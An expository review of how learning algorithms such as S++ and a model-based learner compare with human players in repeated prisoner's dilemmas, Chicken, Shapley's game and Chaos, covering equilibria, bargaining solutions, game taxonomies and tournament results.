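# Comparing learning algorithms with human players in repeated two-player games of conflicting interest

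## Repeated games and the human benchmark

A repeated game is a simple model of a lasting relationship. Two players each choose an action, receive payoffs that depend on both choices, see what the other did, and then face the same choice again, often dozens of times. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied cooperation this way for decades. Computer scientists use the same games to test whether a learning algorithm, a program that adjusts its play based on experience, can deal with people. They compare the algorithm's results with those of human players.

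Games of conflicting interest are the hard cases. The players can gain together, but they disagree about how to divide the gain, or each could gain more at the other's expense. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had 58 people play four such games with one another and with learning algorithms, without knowing which kind of partner they had. ("Partner" here means the other player, even if it is a machine or selfish.) One algorithm, S++, earned about as much from people as people earned from each other, and the researchers concluded that human supremacy in social games was "no longer a given". Four years later, the same five researchers and four others reported in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) that S++ "does not consistently forge cooperative relationships with people". Both statements are true, but they answer different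 questions, and much of the difficulty in this field is keeping track of which question a given experiment answers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a normal-form game both players choose an action at the same time and a table gives the payoff to each. The prisoner's dilemma is the best known. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used these payoffs, with the player's own first and the partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
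|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 1.00 |
| **Player defects** | 1.00, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 |

Suppose the two players meet only once. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 1.00 by defecting and 0.60 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 0.20 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and since the table is symmetric the partner can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0.20 each. This outcome is the single-round game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Joint cooperation would triple both payoffs, so moving to it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, but both players would have to switch.

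A player's maximin value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the partner does. In this game it is 0.20: a player who always defects gets 0.20 at worst, and any cooperation risks a zero. That number is the floor under every bargain, since a player has no reason to accept a deal that pays less than it could secure by refusing to deal at all.

### What repetition changes

When two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. In theory, how much this helps them cooperate depends on whether they know when the game will end. If both know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, because the other cannot retaliate afterward. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. People do not play this way. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher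 of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the two did not defect throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025), people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by leaving the end open. After every round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and cooperation can hold because the players never know that a round is the last. It can be sustained if both players use a trigger strategy, in which each offers a deal and punishes the other for departing from it. In the harshest version, a player cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every later round. Against this strategy, a player who keeps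 the deal expects a total of 0.60/(1 − δ). A player who breaks it gets 1.00 now and 0.20 in each later round, for an expected total of 1.00 + 0.20δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more, which makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium.

Repetition also makes many other outcomes equilibria. Permanent mutual defection is still one. If the game is likely enough to continue, so is a lopsided deal in which one player cooperates in every round and the other in only two rounds out of five. The first player then averages 0.24 per round and the second 0.84, but the first still does better than the 0.20 it would get from permanent mutual defection. The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists passed it around in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Once the continuation probability is high enough, any pair of average payoffs that the players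 can produce, and that gives each of them more than its maximin value, is the result of some equilibrium. Equilibrium play can therefore include mutual cooperation in any share of the rounds, from none to all.

A player can know the payoff table and have unlimited computing power and still not know what to do in round one, because the right strategy depends on the partner. The best reply to a partner that ignores earlier rounds is to defect every time, but against the harsh trigger strategy, a single defection lowers the player's payoff by 0.40 in every remaining round. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, famously won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. But when other researchers restaged the tournament some twenty years later with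 different entrants, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The obvious remedy is to learn during play, but the partner may be learning too. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) write in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that among several learners "one cannot separate learning from teaching". In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating with a partner who is currently defecting lowers a player's payoff by 0.20 a round, and a program that computes its best reply to the partner's past behaviour will treat it as a mistake. Cooperating in that situation is worthwhile only if it changes what the partner does next.

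### Why poker is easier to score

Two-player poker avoids most of these difficulties because it is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses, so there is no joint gain to negotiate over. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, explain that a player who uses a Nash equilibrium strategy in such a game will not lose on average, whatever the other player does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the two take turns in each seat. Equilibrium strategies lack this guarantee in other games. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing program, notes that equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable, so if the players choose theirs from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

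In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly if their strategies belong to different equilibria. If one player uses the harsh trigger strategy, which is part of a cooperative equilibrium, and the other always defects, which is part of another, the first averages 0.196 over 50 rounds and the second 0.216. Together they earn about a third of what they could have.

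A safe strategy is not always the most profitable one, even in zero-sum games. Shoham and colleagues observe that the winners of rock-paper-scissors championships are never equilibrium players, since choosing each throw a third of the time does not exploit other players' habits. Everyone still agrees on what winning means in such games, but in the prisoner's dilemma, finishing ahead of the partner is almost worthless as a test. A player who always defects can never finish behind, because in every round it either earns 1.00 to its partner's 0 or both earn 0.20. Against a partner that retaliates, however, it earns about a third of what cooperation would have earned. Tit-for-tat can never finish ahead of its partner, yet it had the highest total score in both of Axelrod's tournaments.

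Judging players by their earnings requires a standard for how much is good, and one possible source is theory. Ismail (2022), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, proposes that a pair of strategies should give each player more than a Nash equilibrium would, even if the other player switches to a strategy more profitable for itself. Two players who cooperate unconditionally fail this test, as they should, because either would earn nothing if the other started defecting. The test seems a sound guard against rewarding gullibility, but it applies to the two strategies together, and an algorithm playing against a stranger controls only one of them.

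Human performance is the usual standard, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used it as their "benchmark of success". The choice is reasonable partly because such an algorithm would eventually have to deal with people. People are also fairly good at these games. Ismail points to a large body of experiments in which they earn more than the equilibrium prediction, including in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Observing people also at least narrows the range of likely outcomes where theory permits almost anything. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. They treat such evidence as an empirical solution to the problem of multiple equilibria.

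Human performance is a variable benchmark. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that human play changes with the wording of the game, the time allowed and the amount of random noise, and their own 58 participants were almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from a university campus. The benchmark can also be low. Crandall and colleagues report that the people in their first set of matches failed to cooperate consistently even with each other, so an algorithm can match them and still miss much of the gain available from cooperation.

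### Who plays whom

An algorithm can be compared with human players in three ways. It can play against people, it can play copies of itself while people play other people, or the algorithm and the people can each play against the same third player, usually another program. The 2014 study used all three, and its overall conclusion in favour of S++ draws on all of them.

Only direct play shows how an algorithm fares with people, but the result means little unless pairs of people also play under the same conditions. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) includes both. Its 234 participants played prisoner's dilemmas of open-ended length, some with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 and some with another person. Both groups used the same software and had the same payoffs, so a difference in behaviour can be attributed to the partner.

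Self-play, a match between two players of the same type, is easier to run but its results are far easier to misread. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that copies of S++ earned more from each other than people did. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that Q-learning algorithms, which estimate by trial and error what each action is worth, tend to cooperate less than people do, particularly when cooperation is risky. Neither finding covers an algorithm paired with a person. It is easy to design a program that does very well in self-play but very badly with people. For example, it could open with defect, cooperate, defect, and then cooperate forever with any partner that opened the same way and defect forever against everyone else. It would average nearly 0.60 with its copy but end up near 0.20 with most people.

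Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe an earlier program, DORA, that learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play alone. It was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version, but in the full seven-player game, which mixes competition with cooperation, it played poorly with anything other than itself. They suggest that there may be infinitely many conventions for cooperating, that people use only a few of them, and that self-play would not necessarily find those few even with infinite computing power. When they trained a new program to stay close to recorded human play, two versions of it ranked first and third in a tournament with 62 people.

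Giving the algorithm and the human the same third player has the merit of holding the partner's program fixed. In the 2014 study, S++ tended to earn more than people did against a model-based learner, a program that estimates how its partner responds and computes a best reply. That is evidence about who plays better against this particular program, but it can mislead about how well an algorithm would do against people. If the third player always cooperated, a program that always defects would earn 1.00 a round, while a human who cooperated would earn 0.60. If that program then played the human, the human would soon defect too, and the program would earn 0.20 a round.

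Direct play between algorithms and people is therefore the better comparison, but for a long time hardly anyone could run it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimate that participants will reasonably tolerate at most about 100 rounds, whereas many algorithms needed thousands to learn good behaviour in even the simplest games. At ten seconds a round, 100 rounds take about 17 minutes and 5,000 take about 14 hours.

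Poker programs escape this limit because they can learn beforehand. Brown and Sandholm explain that Pluribus worked out its basic strategy in eight days of play against copies of itself and did not try to adapt to its human opponents' habits at the table. Such training can only partly prepare a program for a repeated game with a stranger, because the program must also learn what that particular partner will accept or punish, and it has no evidence of this until the first round.

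## Choosing the games

A game's payoff table determines how much the players can gain by cooperating, how risky it is to try, and how easily they can see what cooperation would look like. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, two others that theorists have studied for decades, and one they designed themselves. They wanted each to represent a different situation in which strangers find it hard to compromise.

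### What counts as cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two actions is named "cooperate", so researchers can measure mutual cooperation by counting how often both players choose it. Most games have no such label, so Crandall and colleagues define mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself, and its gain is its average payoff minus that value. Among the outcomes that give both players at least their maximin values, the solution is the one with the largest product of the two gains. An outcome can be a single cell of the payoff table or a pattern over several rounds, such as taking turns.

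In the 2014 prisoner's dilemma, both maximin values are 0.20. Constant mutual cooperation gives the highest product, since each player averages 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.16. If the players instead take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each averages 0.50 and the product is 0.30² = 0.09. The lopsided deal described earlier, which gives one player 0.24 and the other 0.84, has a product of 0.04 × 0.64, or about 0.03. Permanent mutual defection has a product of zero.

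Multiplying the gains has two advantages over adding them. The product is zero if either player gains nothing, so it favours outcomes that both have reason to accept. The choice of outcome also does not depend on the units. Changing one player's payoffs from dollars to cents would make every product a hundred times larger, so the same outcome would still have the largest product, whereas a sum would then give almost all the weight to that player.

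The Nash bargaining solution is a standard for the pair, but a single player can sometimes earn more by departing from it. The favoured player in the lopsided deal gets 0.84 a round, well above 0.60. Crandall and colleagues therefore treat a player's total payoff as the ultimate measure of success and mutual cooperation as a supporting one. The two measures usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 in the last of their three studies with people.

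### Chicken, Shapley's game and Chaos

Chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove game, is about standing firm. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used these payoffs, again with the player's own first:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays a** | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| **Player plays b** | 1.00, 0.33 | 0, 0 |

Action a means yielding and b means standing firm. A player who always yields gets at least 0.33, and any use of b lowers that guarantee, so the maximin value is 0.33. If both play a, the product of their gains over the maximin value is (0.84 − 0.33)² = 0.26. If they take turns standing firm, each averages 0.665 and the product is about 0.11. If one always stands firm and the other always yields, the product is zero, because the player who yields gets only the maximin value. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes this product, is for both to play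 a.

The main obstacle is bullying. If a player plays b in every round, its partner can earn either 0.33 or nothing. A partner that considers only the current round will yield, and the bully then earns 1.00 a round, more than it would by cooperating. If the partner resists, it loses 0.33 a round and the bully loses 1.00, but the partner benefits only if the bully eventually gives up. An algorithm that always plays the best reply to its partner's past behavior is therefore easy to bully, while one that never yields will do terribly against another of its kind.

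Shapley's game, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Each player has three actions: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, a tie also pays both players 0, so they share an interest in avoiding ties. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the time against any partner and so averages 1/3, which is the maximin value. If the players take turns winning, each averages 1/2. The product of their gains over the maximin value is then (1/2 − 1/3)² = 1/36, which is the maximum because the two payoffs never add up to more than 1. The sum of the payoffs would not help in choosing a target here, because it is the same whether one player wins every round or they take turns.

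The players can take turns winning if one always plays *a* and the other alternates between *b*, which loses to it, and *c*, which beats it. But the second player then has to lose every other round on purpose, and the first has to keep playing *a* after losing. Neither is a best reply to what the partner has just done. The best reply to *a* is *c*, the best reply to *c* is *b*, and the best reply to *b* is *a*, so each adjustment gives the partner a reason to adjust too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues included this game because most learning algorithms fail to settle on any stable behaviour in it.

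Their own game, Chaos, also has three actions for each player. They designed it so that the right action would not be immediately obvious. Like the prisoner's dilemma, it has one equilibrium when played once, and three Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither player can gain without the other losing. Unlike the other games, it is not symmetric. In the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken, players looking for a fair deal can choose the outcome that gives both the same high payoff. Chaos gives the two players different payoffs, so they have to work out what a reasonable deal would be before they can steer each other towards it. The researchers expected this to make compromise harder to learn.

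Using a more complex game such as Chaos also changes what the comparison measures. S++ computes candidate strategies from the payoff table before the first round, while people see the same table on a screen and have to reason in their heads. If an algorithm beats people at Chaos, some of its advantage may come from better arithmetic, which is little evidence that it deals better with a partner. This objection applies less to the simpler games.

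### How payoffs make cooperation easier or harder

Knowing the best joint outcome does not tell a researcher how hard it is to reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, game theorists write T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating with a defector. In the 2014 game these are 1.00, 0.60, 0.20 and 0. With these symbols, the earlier calculation for the harsh trigger strategy becomes a general formula. Two players who both use that strategy have no reason to break the deal when

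δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which gives the familiar 0.5 for the 2014 payoffs. Raising R to 0.90 would lower the threshold to 0.125, and lowering it to 0.45 would raise the threshold to about 0.69. All three versions are prisoner's dilemmas.

The same reasoning applies to the other two symmetric games. In Chicken, a player who breaks the deal gets 1.00 once. The partner can then stand firm forever, which leaves the offender with at best 0.33 a round. Cooperation can therefore hold when δ is at least 0.16/0.67, or 0.24. In Shapley's game, a player whose turn it is to lose can win instead, after which the partner plays at random forever and both average 1/3. Taking turns can therefore hold only if δ is at least 0.82.

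| Game | Maximin value | Nash bargaining solution | Average payoff to each | Lowest δ that can sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.33 | Both play a | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.20 | Both cooperate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Shapley's game | 0.33 | Take turns winning | 0.50 | 0.82 |

These thresholds are a minimum requirement, but they predict behavior poorly. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, point out that S does not appear in the formula for the prisoner's dilemma because the calculation assumes that each player is certain of the other's strategy. Real players are not certain, and one who cooperates in the first round gets S if the other defects.

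The basin of attraction of always defecting takes this risk into account. Suppose a player thinks its partner will either use the harsh trigger strategy or always defect, and has to choose between the same two strategies. The basin is the range of beliefs for which always defecting is the better choice. With the 2014 payoffs and δ = 0.75, the expected totals over the whole game are:

| | Partner uses trigger strategy | Partner always defects |
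|---|---|---|
| **Player uses trigger strategy** | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| **Player always defects** | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The trigger strategy gains 0.80 if the partner uses it too and loses 0.20 if the partner always defects. It is therefore worth using if the player thinks there is at least a 0.20/(0.80 + 0.20) = 20% chance of meeting another trigger player, and the basin has size 0.2. If cooperating with a defector gave a payoff of −0.40 instead of 0, the equilibrium threshold would still be 0.5, but the possible loss would rise to 0.60. The basin would grow to 0.43, so a player would need to be more than twice as confident that its partner uses the trigger strategy.

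People respond to this risk. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder analysed 161 laboratory sessions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 2,612 participants. They used a closely related threshold, the continuation probability at which the basin covers exactly half of the possible beliefs (0.6 for the 2014 payoffs). People cooperated 10.5% of the time where δ was too low for any equilibrium to support cooperation, 18.6% where an equilibrium could support it but δ was below this threshold, and 53.6% above the threshold. Most of the increase therefore appeared once cooperation was also fairly safe. Near the threshold, outcomes can vary greatly between groups. When they simulated very long sessions at intermediate values, cooperation rates still ranged from zero to 79%, and they advise caution about experiments in that region with only a few sessions.

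By this measure, cooperation should have been easy in the 2014 prisoner's dilemma. Its games lasted 50 to 57 rounds and the players did not know the length, so there was no exact δ. A game that lasts 50 rounds on average, however, has a δ of 0.98. At that δ, trying the trigger strategy risks 0.20 and could gain about 19, so the basin is only about 1%. Weak incentives are therefore a poor explanation for why people failed to cooperate consistently in that study.

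Experience affects how people play repeated games. In most of the laboratory experiments, each person played many supergames, a supergame being one complete repeated game with one partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that where no equilibrium supports cooperation, people cooperate less as they gain experience, until they hardly cooperate at all. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that the same work found no apparent effect of the continuation probability δ in people's first supergame, but a substantial effect later. People who are new to a payoff table may not have absorbed how much cooperation is worth, so letting them practise makes for a more demanding human benchmark.

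### The 144 two-by-two games

Researchers can also choose games more systematically. In a 2×2 game each player has two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. If each player ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), without ties, and the exact payoffs are ignored, each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 576 tables. Reordering the rows or columns does not change the game, so each game appears four times, which leaves 144 distinct structures. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published a taxonomy of such games in the 1960s that had 78 entries, because they counted two games as one if they differed only in which player had which role. David Robinson and David Goforth arranged all 144 in a "periodic table" in 2005.

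In this table, games are neighbours if a small change in ranking turns one into the other. The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are close together. In both, a player's favourite outcome is to defect (or stand firm) while the partner cooperates, and mutual cooperation comes second. The worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is being the only cooperator, while in Chicken it is when neither player yields. Swapping those two ranks for both players turns the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken and makes a bully's threat effective, because yielding is then better than fighting back.

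The classification gives researchers a list of games to sample from. Crandall and colleagues used all 144 structures to compare 25 algorithms, and the results show why testing on a single game is risky. Strategies that do well in prisoner's dilemmas, including versions of tit-for-tat, were not consistently effective across the full set. A generalised tit-for-tat ranked eleventh by average earnings in games of 100 rounds and twenty-second in games of 50,000.

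However, an average over the whole table should be read with care. In 36 of the 144 structures, the same outcome is best for both players, so they have no conflict over where to end up. In another six, the players' rankings are exactly opposed, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. A study of conflicting interest should leave out both groups or report them separately.

Rankings also omit much of what makes a game difficult. Crandall and colleagues note that the Nash bargaining solution depends on the actual payoffs and can differ between games with the same structure. For example, if R is lowered to 0.45 in the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns still averages 0.50 and so beats constant cooperation. The classification does not cover larger games, including Shapley's game and Chaos, which made up half of the 2014 selection.

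### How people play across many games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt to sample 2×2 games with human players. The researchers used Robinson and Goforth's classification to generate 2,416 games with varied payoffs, about 17 times as many as the largest earlier collection. They left out games whose only equilibria require players to randomise. Each of 4,673 people played 20 games, for a total of 93,460 choices.

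The researchers trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each action from the payoff table alone. They scored simpler theories by the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that each one achieved. Nash equilibrium achieved 22%. A model in which people think one step ahead about the other player, make random errors and dislike risk achieved 82%. Letting the amount of error and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game raised this to 97%.

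People's choices thus became noisier in some games than in others, and Zhu and colleagues identified features that predict which games have noisier choices. These include the number of steps of reasoning needed to find the equilibrium, how hard it is to compare the two actions' payoffs, and how unequal or asymmetric the two players' payoffs are. They combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about a thousand new people. In more complex games, people took longer and were less sure they had chosen well, although both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

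Participants in this study played each game once, with a new partner each time, and saw no results until the end, so they could not reward or punish anyone or learn from their mistakes. The 22% figure therefore cannot be used to predict how people behave after 30 rounds with the same partner. The study is still relevant to their first move, and to the human benchmark more generally. If people make more errors in asymmetric games that take more reasoning, a researcher who picks such games will tend to get a weaker benchmark. Chaos seems to be such a game, although it is 3×3 and Zhu and colleagues did not test games of that size.

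### Whether a few games can represent the rest

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on a small number of games is a weakness, and that a full comparison would need to test a wider variety more systematically. Recruiting 5,800 people instead of 58 would have given a much more precise estimate of how S++ performs in those four games, but no information about how it performs in a fifth. Results also varied from game to game, which suggests that a different four could have produced a different overall average.

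Crandall and colleagues argue that a few games are informative if they are representative. For their later matches with people, they chose five games to cover different classes in the periodic table of 2×2 games. The three games in their final study, the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, came from different payoff families, which are groups of games with similar equilibrium payoffs. They also report that their algorithm did well with other algorithms across every class of 2×2 game. They write that this evidence and their choice of games give them "some confidence" that the results will generalise.

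Choosing one game from each of several families is better than choosing several versions of the same dilemma, because it would expose a specialist such as tit-for-tat. But it would miss differences between games in the same family, which can also affect how people play. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's cooperation ranged from about 10% to over 50% depending on the size of the payoffs and the chance of another round, even though the ranking of outcomes stayed the same.

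Matches between algorithms are even weaker evidence for a claim about people. The same paper reports that S++ was the best of the 25 algorithms when playing other algorithms but did not consistently establish cooperation with people. Its success with other algorithms across 144 game structures evidently did not carry over to people, even in four games.

Testing an algorithm on a few games is better for refuting a claim of general social skill than for establishing one. An algorithm that repeatedly fails to cooperate with people in Chicken lacks a general ability to cooperate with people, even if it cooperates in other games. If it succeeds in Chicken and three other games, we can safely conclude only that it succeeds in those games with those payoffs, though it is reasonable to guess that it would also succeed in very similar games.

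A broader test would be feasible. Crandall and colleagues' three studies with people included 472 repeated games. Spreading the same number over the 144 structures, with the payoffs drawn at random, would give about three games per structure. That is far too few to measure how well an algorithm does in any one structure, but it could be enough to estimate its average performance across them, which is what a claim of general skill refers to.

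## Choosing algorithms that learn fast enough, and how the model-based learner works

A match with a person can last about 100 rounds at most, so researchers learn little from an algorithm that is still experimenting when the match ends. They can easily check for this in advance by running each candidate against a copy of itself many times and seeing how it plays by round 100. Crandall, in *Learning in Real-Time in Repeated Games Using Experts*, set a stricter goal of effective play within tens of moves.

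### Eight algorithms against their own copies

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues put eight algorithms through this kind of test in their prisoner's dilemma and averaged the results of 50 trials.

| Algorithms | Average payoff within 100 rounds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3, Satisficing, Sarsa, WoLF-PHC, M-Qubed | 0.40 to 0.45 | Still exploring |
| Fictitious play, model-based learner | 0.20 | Mutual defection |
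| S++ | 0.60 | Mutual cooperation |

Two players who choose at random would average 0.45, the mean of the four payoffs in the table, so the five algorithms in the top row had learned almost nothing. They settled on cooperation or defection only much later.

At round 100 these five were still earning about twice as much as fictitious play and the model-based learner. Ranking the candidates by payoff would therefore have favoured algorithms that had not yet learned anything over two that had learned to defect. The relevant criterion at this stage is whether an algorithm's behaviour has settled, because a short match can't show how it plays against people before then.

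Of the three algorithms that learned fast enough, the researchers dropped fictitious play because they considered it too short-sighted to find profitable compromises in many games. They kept the model-based learner to represent older methods and S++ to represent newer ones.

The test covered only one game and one kind of partner, and its results also depend on each algorithm's settings. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes choosing settings that worked well over the first 1,000 rounds without harming long-run results. Tuning for only the first 100 rounds could probably have made some of the slow algorithms settle sooner, perhaps on worse behaviour.

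### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

The 2018 tournament, with its 25 algorithms and 144 game structures, was much broader. Crandall and colleagues ran matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds and ranked the algorithms on six measures:

- **Average payoff** across all games and partners.
- **Best score**, the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any of the other 24 did.
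- **Worst-case score**, the algorithm's lowest relative result.
- **Success under the replicator dynamic**, a simulation of evolution in which algorithms that earn more become more common. It ran for 10,000 generations.
- **Results in two kinds of elimination tournament**, each counted as a separate measure.

The evolutionary and elimination measures change the mix of partners over time. An algorithm that gets most of its payoff from weak partners can have a high average, but it loses that payoff once those partners are gone.

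Six measures at three game lengths give 18 rankings. The table shows how some of the algorithms ranked by average payoff, followed by their mean rank across all 18.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean of 18 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8.1 |
| Model-based learner | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8.5 |
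| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14 | 19 | 23 | 18.1 |
| WMA | 21 | 21 | 15 | 19.2 |
| Random play | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

S++ came first or second in every ranking, and no other algorithm was nearly as consistent. Bully, which insists on the deal that gives it the highest payoff and punishes refusal, tied for the best average payoff in the longest games but ranked twentieth on worst-case score.

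The algorithms' ranking depended heavily on the length of the game. M-Qubed was fourth in games of 50,000 rounds but fourteenth in games of 100, so a researcher choosing an opponent for people should ignore its long-run result. Fictitious play fell from second in the 100-round games to fourteenth in the 50,000-round games.

At 100 rounds, fictitious play ranked above the model-based learner on all six measures, although Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had dropped fictitious play in their earlier screening and kept the model-based learner. Their reason for dropping it still has some force, since many of the 144 game structures require little or no compromise. But the model-based learner was not the strongest older algorithm at the game length that matters for people. Even if people outperform it, other older algorithms might have done better.

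### Why specialists in the prisoner's dilemma and poker did poorly

The tournament's version of generous tit-for-tat, also called Godfather, extends tit-for-tat to any game. It offers the Nash bargaining solution and punishes a partner that profits by departing from it. Crandall and colleagues attribute its poor results in longer games to its failure to adapt.

In Chicken, this failure can halve a player's payoff. If the partner stands firm in every round, a player who adapts will yield and get 0.33 a round. Under Crandall's punishment rule, Godfather yields in one round, punishes the partner by standing firm in the next, and then returns to its original offer. It alternates between 0.33 and 0 for the whole match, an average of 0.165 a round. This persistence is useful only against a partner that is learning.

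Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and WMA have a different problem. They are designed to minimise regret, which is also the central method in champion poker programs. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always following its best available strategy, assuming that its partner would have made the same moves.

That assumption fails badly against tit-for-tat. Crandall works through an example of 20 rounds in which a player either always cooperates or always defects:

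- **Always cooperating** earns 0.60 a round. Tit-for-tat cooperates throughout, and constant defection against those same moves would have earned 1.00. The regret is 0.40.
- **Always defecting** earns 1.00 in the first round and 0.20 in the other 19, an average of 0.24. Since no other strategy would have earned more against the moves that tit-for-tat actually made, the regret is zero.

A program that minimises regret would therefore choose a strategy that averages 0.24 over one that averages 0.60. Crandall proposes a different measure, disappointment, which accounts for how the partner would have responded to the alternative strategy. By this measure, always cooperating scores zero and always defecting scores 0.36. Researchers can use disappointment to judge a match with a known program, but a player facing a stranger cannot calculate it during play, because that requires knowing how the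 stranger would have replied to moves the player never made.

In two-player zero-sum games, minimising regret can lead a program towards equilibrium strategies that make it hard to exploit at poker. However, *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (2014) notes that in games with shared gains, it is unclear which equilibrium a program should compute. A method can therefore excel at poker and still have no way to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

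Slow learning, as well as regret, contributed to these poor rankings. Exp3 was slow in the self-play test, and its rank by average payoff rose from nineteenth in games of 100 rounds to eleventh in games of 50,000.

### Fictitious play

The model-based learner is easiest to understand as an extension of fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. A player using fictitious play counts how often its partner has chosen each action and treats those proportions as the probabilities for the next round. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in that round. For example, if the partner has played rock 60% of the time in rock-paper-scissors, paper will usually have the highest expected payoff.

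*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that this method wrongly assumes the partner's strategy is fixed. The mistake does not always matter, since according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey, fictitious play reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, even though both players are adapting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, fictitious play always defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff in the current round whatever the partner's past moves. In Chicken, if the partner stands firm with probability q, the expected payoff is 0.84(1 − q) + 0.33q for yielding and 1 − q for standing firm, so yielding is better when q is above about 0.33. Fictitious play therefore yields to any partner that has stood firm in more than about a third of the earlier rounds, and it cannot hold out for a better deal later.

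### How the model-based learner works

The model-based learner keeps the counting but adds a one-round memory and the ability to plan ahead. Crandall gives a full specification of this design, with settings, under the name BR1. In each round it does the following:

1. **It identifies the current state.** The state is simply what both players did in the previous round. The prisoner's dilemma has four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the learner's own action first. A game with three actions each has nine.
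2. **It estimates the partner's next move.** The learner keeps separate counts for each state. If mutual cooperation has occurred ten times and the partner cooperated in the following round on nine of those occasions, the estimated probability of cooperation after CC is 0.9.
3. **It computes a best reply.** Using a method called value iteration, it works out which action in each state will bring the most over the rest of the game, if its estimates are right.
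4. **It occasionally plays at random.** This lets it collect evidence about actions that it would otherwise avoid.

Value iteration needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later payoffs. A payoff one round ahead counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, and one two rounds ahead counts γ² times as much. γ works like the continuation probability δ in the earlier calculations, but δ describes the game, while γ is a setting in the program, which Crandall sets to 0.95.

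Let p be the estimated probability that the partner will cooperate in the current state, and let V(CC), V(CD) and so on be the values of the four possible next states. The two actions are then worth:

- **Cooperate:** p[0.60 + γV(CC)] + (1 − p)[0 + γV(CD)]
- **Defect:** p[1.00 + γV(DC)] + (1 − p)[0.20 + γV(DD)]

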